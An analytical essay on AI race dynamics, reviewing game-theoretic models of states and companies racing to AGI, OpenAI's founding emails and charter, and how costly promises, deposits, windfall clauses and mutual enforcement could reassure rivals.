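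The race speeds up if each state believes it is the more careful one, which can happen even though they cannot all be right. Suppose a state thinks its own system is 85% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%. It would then expect to lose another 50 by letting the rival go first, which raises the advantage of leading from 80 to 130. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000, the advantage would be 580. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Because of it, the people most worried about a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry.

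Tan also argues that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. A disaster might convince them that AGI was less safe than they had thought, but in the example, lowering the chance that AGI is safe from 85% to 50% only raises the prize needed to start a race from 5.9 to 10.

### If the rival might wait too

Tan's result depends on what a state expects if it holds back. In his model, when one state waits, the other deploys at once, with the same risk of catastrophe. If both waited, neither would deploy yet, and a payoff of 0 is better than −70. They could also use the time to make AGI safer. With Tan's safety function and a learning rate of 0.5 a year, 2.2 more years of research would cut the risk from 15% to 5%, which would raise the payoff from leading to 40.

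This turns the race into a stag hunt. If both states try to deploy and each is equally likely to be first, each has an expected payoff of −110. A state should wait if it thinks there is less than a 64% chance that its rival will deploy. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 10,000, the state should wait unless that chance was above 97%. A larger catastrophe again gives both sides more reason to wait, as long as each sees some chance that the other will hold back. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that each side takes the other's acceleration for granted, so his model describes rivals who no longer see that chance.

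*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two states choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. The winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and none if it paused. A state that pauses is less likely to win but still can, so one side's restraint lowers the risk for both. In Tan's model, a state that waits does not reduce the risk.

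Their formulas give the following results for two equal states when the loser gets nothing. The harm from a catastrophe is measured relative to the value of winning safely.

| Cost of a catastrophe | When progress is fairly predictable | When progress is less predictable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.5 | Both race | Depends on trust |
| 5 | Depends on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

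A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% in the middle column, but only to 68% in the last column, where cutting corners is therefore less tempting. In this case, uncertainty about who would win favours restraint.

A clear lead can help too, but the rival may race to catch up while the leader pauses. Suppose progress is fairly predictable and one state would win 88% of the time if both took equal care. If a catastrophe is between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and its rival races. Above 3.6 times, both pause, even if neither trusts the other.

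The "moratorium" in Roussel and colleagues' model is closer to very careful development than to a ban. When both states pause, one of them still wins the full prize, and the danger is gone. A real ban would postpone the prize, and nobody knows how much research would make superintelligence safe. The model is therefore better evidence that selfish states might agree to be careful than that they would agree to stop.

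Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously. They point out that 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and that several governments have since set up AI safety institutes. But a government could do both and still rate the harm from a catastrophe too low for the model to predict a pause.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other. Powerful new weapons and the option of a preemptive strike make this competition worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, although repetition often helps rivals cooperate by letting them punish cheating. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that build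 up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. Shared danger can therefore restrain rivals in this model, as it does in Roussel and colleagues' model.

### Does it help to know who is ahead?

Rivals in a race also choose how much care to take, and their choice depends on what they know about their rank. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give each team a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which equals the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins.

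The table applies their formulas to two teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A higher μ means skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Maximum capability (μ) | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

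The race is safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, because no team can tell whether it needs to cut corners. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team can win only if its rival is weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 in capability, it can stay ahead only by cutting its safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

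The harm from public knowledge of capabilities depends on how hostile the teams are. If each team considers a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster and μ is 0.5, the risk of disaster is 67% when both teams' capabilities are public, 78% when each team knows only its own, and 50% when teams know neither.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the competitor with the best score always wins. It introduces "decisiveness", which measures how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. There is little to gain by cutting corners if a lead of 0.1 gives only a 52.5% chance of winning, but much more if it gives an 88% chance.

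They find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In their main illustration, it becomes more dangerous when a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. Below that level, public knowledge is safer because it reassures rivals when they are far apart, and close rivals have less reason to take risks. This supports Kreps's case for a more transparent AI race, unless a small lead is likely to decide it. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge in this model, but a company cannot easily avoid learning how good its own AI is.

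The missile race of the 1950s shows how a country can speed up because it wrongly fears it is behind. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up its forces quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the space race, in which the public launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was narrowly behind and led it to speed up. They chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it independently. The danger from the missiles was also mainly nuclear war, whereas the model is about accidents during development.

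AI companies know more about their own unreleased models than about their rivals', and what they know about rivals soon goes out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, the evaluator METR reported that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a company six months behind the leader has models that can handle tasks only about a third as long. A company that paused alone for six months would fall behind by the same amount. Task length is a poor measure of military or economic power, but its rapid growth helps explain why companies find even a short pause alarming.

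Tan thinks inspections would have opposite effects at different stages of the race. Early on, proof that a rival is far from AGI would let the leader slow down and work on safety. Near the end, proof that the leader is about to deploy might make its rival rush out an unsafe system. He therefore recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the prize.

### How large a gap permits a pact

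The size of the gap between leader and laggard can also affect whether they agree not to race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a deal in which the laggard stops pursuing the most powerful AI and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards of winning are high, such a deal sometimes works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

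In one numerical example, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of catching up. If it is two behind, both sides prefer the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses to share because the laggard is no longer much of a threat. When AI brings smaller benefits along the way, a very large gap can by itself prevent a race, because a laggard with little hope of winning does not think research is worth the cost.

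The deal is self-enforcing because the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap constant. If it stops sharing, the laggard can resume racing while it is still close enough to compete. Cash would not work as well, because a leader making regular payments would stop once the laggard had fallen too far behind to threaten it, and a laggard paid in full at the start could take the money and race anyway. Stafford and Trager find that sharing can work even if neither side can fully monitor the other.

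They compare this deal to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology. Only nine of the roughly 40 countries that could build a bomb have done so, although alliances with nuclear powers also explain some of this restraint. The comparison is weaker if the discoveries that are safe to share also help the laggard build AGI. The deal also leaves the laggard uninsured, because the leader is sure to reach the most powerful AI first and doesn't have to share it. A government that expected the winner to threaten its survival would want a much better offer.

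Whether a laggard gambles also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, when rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In the example from Roussel and colleagues, the laggard races while its rival pauses, but the contest is more hostile, and losing is worth nothing.

### Promising to share before anyone has won

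A windfall clause would apply similar reasoning to companies. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that companies promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits they make from AI. Companies would make the promise before anyone knows who will earn such profits, and it would cost them nothing if nobody does.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, adds a windfall clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. The clause takes effect only if every company joins, so no company has to give up its profits while its rivals keep theirs. The companies then have less to gain from beating each other, so they take more care over safety.

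In the main example, there are two companies, μ is 2, and each company considers a rival's success half as bad as a disaster. Without a windfall clause, the risk of disaster is 23%, and each company can expect about 58% of the value of a safe win. If both pledge their entire windfall, neither has any reason to cut corners, and the risk falls to zero. Both gain from the pledge if they value the donations at least 58% as much as they would value keeping the profits. The clause may therefore work best if it funds causes the companies care about.

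In Tan's model, the pledge would have to be very large to stop the race. When the prize is worth 100, giving the follower 47% is enough to make leading no more attractive than following. If the money instead goes to causes both sides value equally, the winner has to give away 94%, because a donation reduces the winner's gain without directly compensating the loser.

Bova and colleagues conclude that companies rarely want to leave an early clause once they learn who is ahead. By their own formulas, this seems too optimistic for a full pledge in the main example. If the companies value donations at 60% of private profits, a leader ahead by more than 0.3 would do better without the clause, because it could win fairly safely and keep everything. Since capabilities are random, the lead will be that large about 72% of the time.

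The clause is more stable in a dangerous race. If the companies consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster and μ is 1, the leader would want to leave only about 16% of the time. A pledge made before the companies know their future rank therefore holds best if the race stays close and worst if one company pulls far ahead, which is when the others would most want it to hold.

### What OpenAI's founders feared

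Private emails from the founding of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, show how fear of another group's lead can start a race. In a May 2015 email, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman assumed that somebody would build AI whether or not he did, which is the same assumption that drives Tan's model.

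OpenAI's founders soon wanted to get ahead of their competitors, not just keep up. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes some of their emails. In 2016, Musk warned that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, was becoming more likely to succeed each year, and said it was better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. In July 2017, Ilya Sutskever proposed that OpenAI "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". OpenAI had 600 graphics processors at the time, and he estimated that Google's Brain team had about 100,000. He thought exclusive access to chips designed by the start-up Cerebras could put OpenAI far ahead.

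Buying more chips would have been racing, but getting exclusive access to the best ones would also have kept them from rivals, which is entrenchment. OpenAI was proposing exclusive access while it was still well behind, so a company may look for ways to make a lead last even when it isn't ahead.

The founders also feared each other. When they negotiated over turning OpenAI into a for-profit company in 2017, Musk wanted majority ownership and control. Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". According to the *OpenAI Email Archives*, they shared Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, so they said it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. In the same email, quoted by ABC News in *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, they warned that Musk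 could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

Fear of domination therefore led the same people to seek a decisive lead over other companies and to limit power within their own. They needed one another's consent to set up the new company, but they could race DeepMind without anyone's permission.

These emails are better evidence of motive than a press release because their authors were writing to colleagues. But Sutskever and Brockman were also bargaining over who would run the company, and OpenAI published its selection of them during a lawsuit, to show that Musk had wanted control. The emails show that the founders used fear of an AGI dictatorship as an argument among themselves, but not how much of what they did came from that fear rather than ambition.

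### Promises to stop racing, and reasons to lead

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. If a company in OpenAI's position kept this promise, it could avoid the last and most dangerous part of a race.

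The promise left OpenAI with much discretion, since it would decide whether a rival was safe enough and close enough. Judging closeness is especially hard. If task lengths keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about a hundredfold in two years, so anyone applying the trigger has to predict the abilities of systems far more capable than today's. The charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to have influence, which gave it a reason to race until the trigger applied.

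OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the promise as evidence of good incentives, along with a cap on shareholders' returns meant to stop the company from risking a catastrophe in pursuit of unlimited profits. Like a windfall clause, a cap makes winning less valuable to the winner.

OpenAI has since changed its stated aims. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. In April 2026 it published new principles, which heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes as focusing more on economic benefits than the 2018 charter did. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that in the new principles OpenAI leaves out the promise to step aside and acknowledges that it has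 become a much larger force in the world.

The insurance argument would predict this, because a company gives up more by promising to help the winner as its own chances of winning improve. Other explanations are possible. For example, OpenAI may have decided that the promise made little sense with several strong competitors, since helping one would not stop the rest.

People can also call for a pause and race at the same time. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. According to OpenAI's timeline, he started a competing company, xAI, that same month. He may have hoped to slow his rivals while he caught up, or he may have sincerely wanted everyone to pause but expected the others to refuse.

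In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute answered that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. Alibaba's plan shows that an American company could fall behind if it stopped alone, but it isn't evidence of what Alibaba or the Chinese government would do if both countries stopped.

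Governments use the same argument. President Trump's wish to preserve American leadership could come from fear of a Chinese lead or from wanting the benefits of an American one. OpenAI's 2024 statement that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI" is just as ambiguous, and it also served the company's interests in its dispute with Musk.

A better test of motive would be to propose that all rivals slow down and let inspectors check. Companies and governments that race only out of fear should be willing to agree, while those that race to win should refuse. A refusal would still be hard to interpret, because a frightened government might doubt that the inspections would work.

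## Can promises made before the outcome is known reassure rivals?

A government that expects to lose the AI race has less reason to attack if it believes that the winner will leave it alone. In November 2026, when neither could know who would win, President Trump and President Xi made a promise about the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The promise would not reassure a loser much anyway, because a human could still order an attack.

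Patell and Guest examine a more consequential promise, in which the United States would commit not to threaten another country's survival, even if it acquired AI that made this easy. They call this strategy restraint. The United States would adopt it for its own benefit, because a preventive war with a near-equal would do the country great harm even if it won. Patell and Guest cite the Cold War as a precedent, since the United States at times designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

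### Why rivals would doubt the future winner

The promise has to bind a state that has become far stronger. In the treaty example, each state holds 10 units today. Suppose each deposits all 10 with a neutral third party and forfeits them if it breaks an even split. A winner that takes everything loses its deposit but still has 9,990 units, compared with 5,000 if it keeps its word. Deterring it would take a deposit worth 5,000 units, 500 times what either state owns today.

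The winner's leaders or their aims may also change. No official has ever held as much power as a decisive advantage would bring, so even an official's long record of moderation is weak evidence of how they would use it. Patell and Guest think rivals may assume the worst by default.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that as a rising state grows stronger, its threat to fight becomes more credible but its promise of peace becomes less credible. The promise is hard to believe because a hostile state would also behave well until it was strong enough to stop. In the early 2000s, for example, China cooperated with American-led institutions, and some American observers said a hostile China would have done the same.

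Yoder adds that peaceful states may send only weak signals, because disarming can leave them exposed. Hostile states can then copy those signals cheaply.

### Making the promise costly to break

A costly signal can reveal something about a state's aims, or it can change what the state would gain by breaking its word. Patell and Guest sort these signals by when the state pays and whether its later behaviour affects the cost:

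| Type of signal | When the state pays | Example | Could it stop an aggressive winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that voters and allies would hold it to | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Research on making AI obey published rules | No |
| Installment cost | Over time, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research | No |
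| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | A deposit with a third party | Yes, if the deposit is large enough |

A public pledge alone is probably too weak to reassure rivals. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant United States might not care what other countries thought.

A deposit looks more promising. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Because the United States could keep using the chips, it could leave them there indefinitely, whereas a deposit returned on a fixed date would deter an attack only until that date. An aggressive winner might take the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

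The formal appendix to Patell and Guest's paper shows why the size of the penalty matters. In their model, state A is sure to gain a decisive advantage, and only A knows whether it is aggressive. An aggressive A gains V_D by using its advantage against state B. B loses V_B if A does this, and a smaller amount, c, if B attacks A beforehand.

If A faces a penalty, m, only for breaking a promise, even an aggressive A will keep the promise as long as m is at least V_D. B therefore no longer needs to know whether A is aggressive. The penalty reveals this only in the unusual case where an aggressive A would rather fight immediately than leave its advantage unused.

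Spending that A bears whether or not it later turns on B has no such effect. Suppose V_D is 100 and A has already spent 80 on looking peaceful. It ends up with 20 if it turns on B and −80 if it doesn't, so turning on B still brings it 100 more. An aggressive A also gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, so it will spend at least as much to look harmless.

The penalty must also deter whoever governs A later. If there is a chance p that A will become aggressive enough to ignore it, B should wait only if:

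p ≤ c ÷ V_B

If a preventive war would do B a quarter as much harm as A's aggression, B should attack once it puts the chance of that aggression, p, above 25%. In the model, B's attack always works. If it had only an even chance of stopping A, the threshold would rise to 50%.

Regular talks cannot bind later leaders, but they can help a rival notice when a government's aims are changing. The Super Intelligence Dialogue, which Berkowitz says was due to meet by November, could do this even if it produced no treaty.

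### Giving up the means to attack

The United States could also try to make itself unable to threaten a rival's survival. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. One example is an active shield, a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Its sensors would have to detect who attacked first, and both sides would have reason to fool them. A missile that disabled itself on entering the rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would need to track only its own location. Either kind of weapon would reassure a rival only if it made up much of the American arsenal and the United States could not secretly build ordinary weapons.

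AI developers could instead build systems that refuse to help with such an attack, but they do not yet know how to make AI refuse reliably. The guarantee would also have to cover any later systems that these systems helped build, and inventions with both peaceful and military uses. A rival would also want proof that the United States had no secret system.

Inspectors would find this hard to establish. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for the possibility that governments might spend billions of dollars to evade inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research, concludes that researchers have explored many verification methods but have not worked out how to combine them well or how to put many of them into practice.

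### Why doubt makes restraint easier

Patell and Guest think restraint is hardest to prove to a rival that is sure the United States will become dominant and will want to abuse its position. Real rivals are likely to doubt both, and may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible.

These doubts reduce how much reassurance a rival needs, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose, to extend the earlier example, that a rival will wait as long as it sees no more than a 25% chance of losing its independence. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, the United States must use its promises to persuade the rival that the chance of abuse is no higher than 25%. But suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would get it if so. The chance of American dominance is then 30%, and the rival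 should wait unless it thinks a dominant United States would be more than 83% likely to abuse its power.

The promise also need not last forever. If the rival expects to catch up in ten years, ten years of restraint may be enough.

This slack can disappear quickly. If new evidence raised the chance of American dominance from 30% to 90%, the rival would wait only if it put the chance of abuse at 28% or less. A government that relies on its rival's doubts about future dominance should therefore use the time to build stronger guarantees. But trying to reassure the rival can also reduce those doubts. Patell and Guest warn that new American rules for AI-derived weapons might lead other countries to think such weapons are coming.

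### Agreements that both sides enforce

A country could promise restraint on its own. Forethought suggests four ways two countries could hold each other to a deal.

Rivals could grow at the same pace, inspect each other and retaliate against small violations before they add up. This works only if each side can see the other's strength, both care enough about future cooperation, and no single violation can be decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union both stayed vulnerable, and two AI powers could similarly each keep a way to disable the other's systems. Forethought admits a weakness in this approach, which is that a country might develop the key technologies unnoticed.

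A less ambitious deal might cover only resources likely to be useful within the next 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. Governments would not have to bind successors whose values they cannot predict. But whoever is stronger at renewal will get better terms. Suppose each side then gets the least it would accept plus half of the surplus. A side would get 5,000 units if it had an even chance of winning without a deal, 6,989 if it had a 90% chance, and 9,560 if it had a 99% chance. Both sides can foresee this years ahead, so they have a reason to race before the renewal, which may cause the original deal to break down. Limits on growth that stayed in force until the sides agreed on new terms would reduce this danger.

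AI systems could enforce the terms. A country might authorise one to retaliate against violations even when its leaders would rather back down, or to damage the country's own assets if its government broke the deal. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a cruder automatic penalty. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An AI system could respond faster and more precisely, but the other country would need to verify that it worked as described, and a false alarm could be disastrous. If the system launched a major military response by itself, it would also violate the promise that Trump and Xi made in November.

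Finally, the two countries could jointly build an impartial military force, run by AI and strong enough to punish either of them. In the past, whoever captured such a force could have ruled both. Forethought thinks AI systems designed by both sides could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. Current methods for controlling AI are unreliable, which casts doubt on this idea, and an enforcer stronger than both countries would be especially dangerous if it malfunctioned. In a milder version, the countries would merge some of their functions, as European states did with trade policy and currency, so that each came to depend on the other. Forethought concedes that leaders may find the most promising of these ideas too strange or untested to adopt.

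### Hedging and mutual restraint

A worried state can also learn about a rising rival by containing it to a limited degree, which Yoder calls hedging. Suppose a hostile rising state could gain 4 by acting aggressively now. If the worried state trusts it completely, it can gain 10 by pretending to be friendly until it is stronger, so it pretends. If the worried state contains it somewhat even while it behaves well, pretending might bring only 3, so it acts now and reveals its hostility. A friendly state has no such reason to become aggressive, so a rising state that keeps cooperating under limited containment is more likely to be friendly.

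Schram and Yoder reach a similar result in *Putting Yourself Out There*. In their model, the rising state chooses how far to challenge its rival, and the rival can respond with anything from inaction to full-scale war. When limited responses are available, the two states avoid war, and the rising state can show its aims by holding back.

In *The Uncertainty of Decline*, Yoder looked for this process in historical cases, including British opposition to a rising Germany in the 1890s and Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere as the United States rose. The withdrawal gave the Americans more freedom, and Britain learned something about their intentions from how they used it. The cases largely supported his models, but he found that leaders were mostly unaware of how much they could learn this way. The cases are therefore better evidence that hedging can be informative than that governments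 know how to use it.

The American limits on chip sales to China could work as a hedge. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department tightened them the same week Trump and Xi made their promise, and that Bessent wanted American laboratories to keep their lead. But if Washington would restrict China just as tightly whatever China did, Beijing would gain nothing by cooperating and might reasonably conclude that the limits were meant to keep it behind.

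Mazarr puts more weight on reassurance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, which is the opposite of keeping the peace by threatening sabotage. They could also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, so he combines them with better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience against attack.

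His promise would come from the side that might attack, while Patell and Guest's would come from the side that might win. Each promise makes the other easier to keep. A state can more safely promise not to attack a rival's laboratories if it expects to survive that rival's success, and a leader that does not fear sabotage has less reason to treat its rival as an enemy.

Mazarr's argument depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and that its benefits will take years to arrive. Before much was at stake, each side could then check repeatedly whether the other kept its promises. A sudden leap would allow far fewer checks, and he acknowledges that leaders who expected such a leap might act very differently.

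### How much assurance is enough

Forethought points out that if a deal is attractive enough, both sides can accept some risk that it will fail, especially if they can recover what they staked. Similarly, a promise can prevent an attack by making waiting better than striking, even if some fear remains. For a state with a 20% chance of winning the race, a treaty with a 50% chance of holding raised the chance of success a strike needed to be the better choice from 22% to 61%.

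The promise can also be modest in what it offers. Restraint would protect the loser's survival without giving it half of the prize. The table uses the same state and the same strike, which leaves the attacker with 5,000 units if it succeeds and 1 if it fails:

| What the winner promises to leave the loser | Success a strike needs if the promise has a 50% chance of holding | Success a strike needs if the promise is sure to hold |
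|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 32% | 43% |
| 100 units | 43% | 65% |
| 5,000 units | 61% | 100% |

A half-reliable promise of 100 units, or 1% of the prize, deters this state as effectively as a fully reliable promise of 10 units.

Smaller promises are also easier to believe, because the winner gains less by breaking them. The deposit needed to deter the winner from doing so falls from 5,000 units for an even split to 100 units for a promise of 100. That is still ten times what either state owns today, but Patell and Guest suggest that a deposit could grow with the economy, and it would reach 100 units long before 5,000. As with a windfall clause, each side might accept such terms more readily before it knows who will have to pay.

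Partial assurance would not stop a government that was confident its attack would work. But if Mazarr is right that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites without using nuclear weapons, its generals' honest estimate of the chance of success may be below even 43%.
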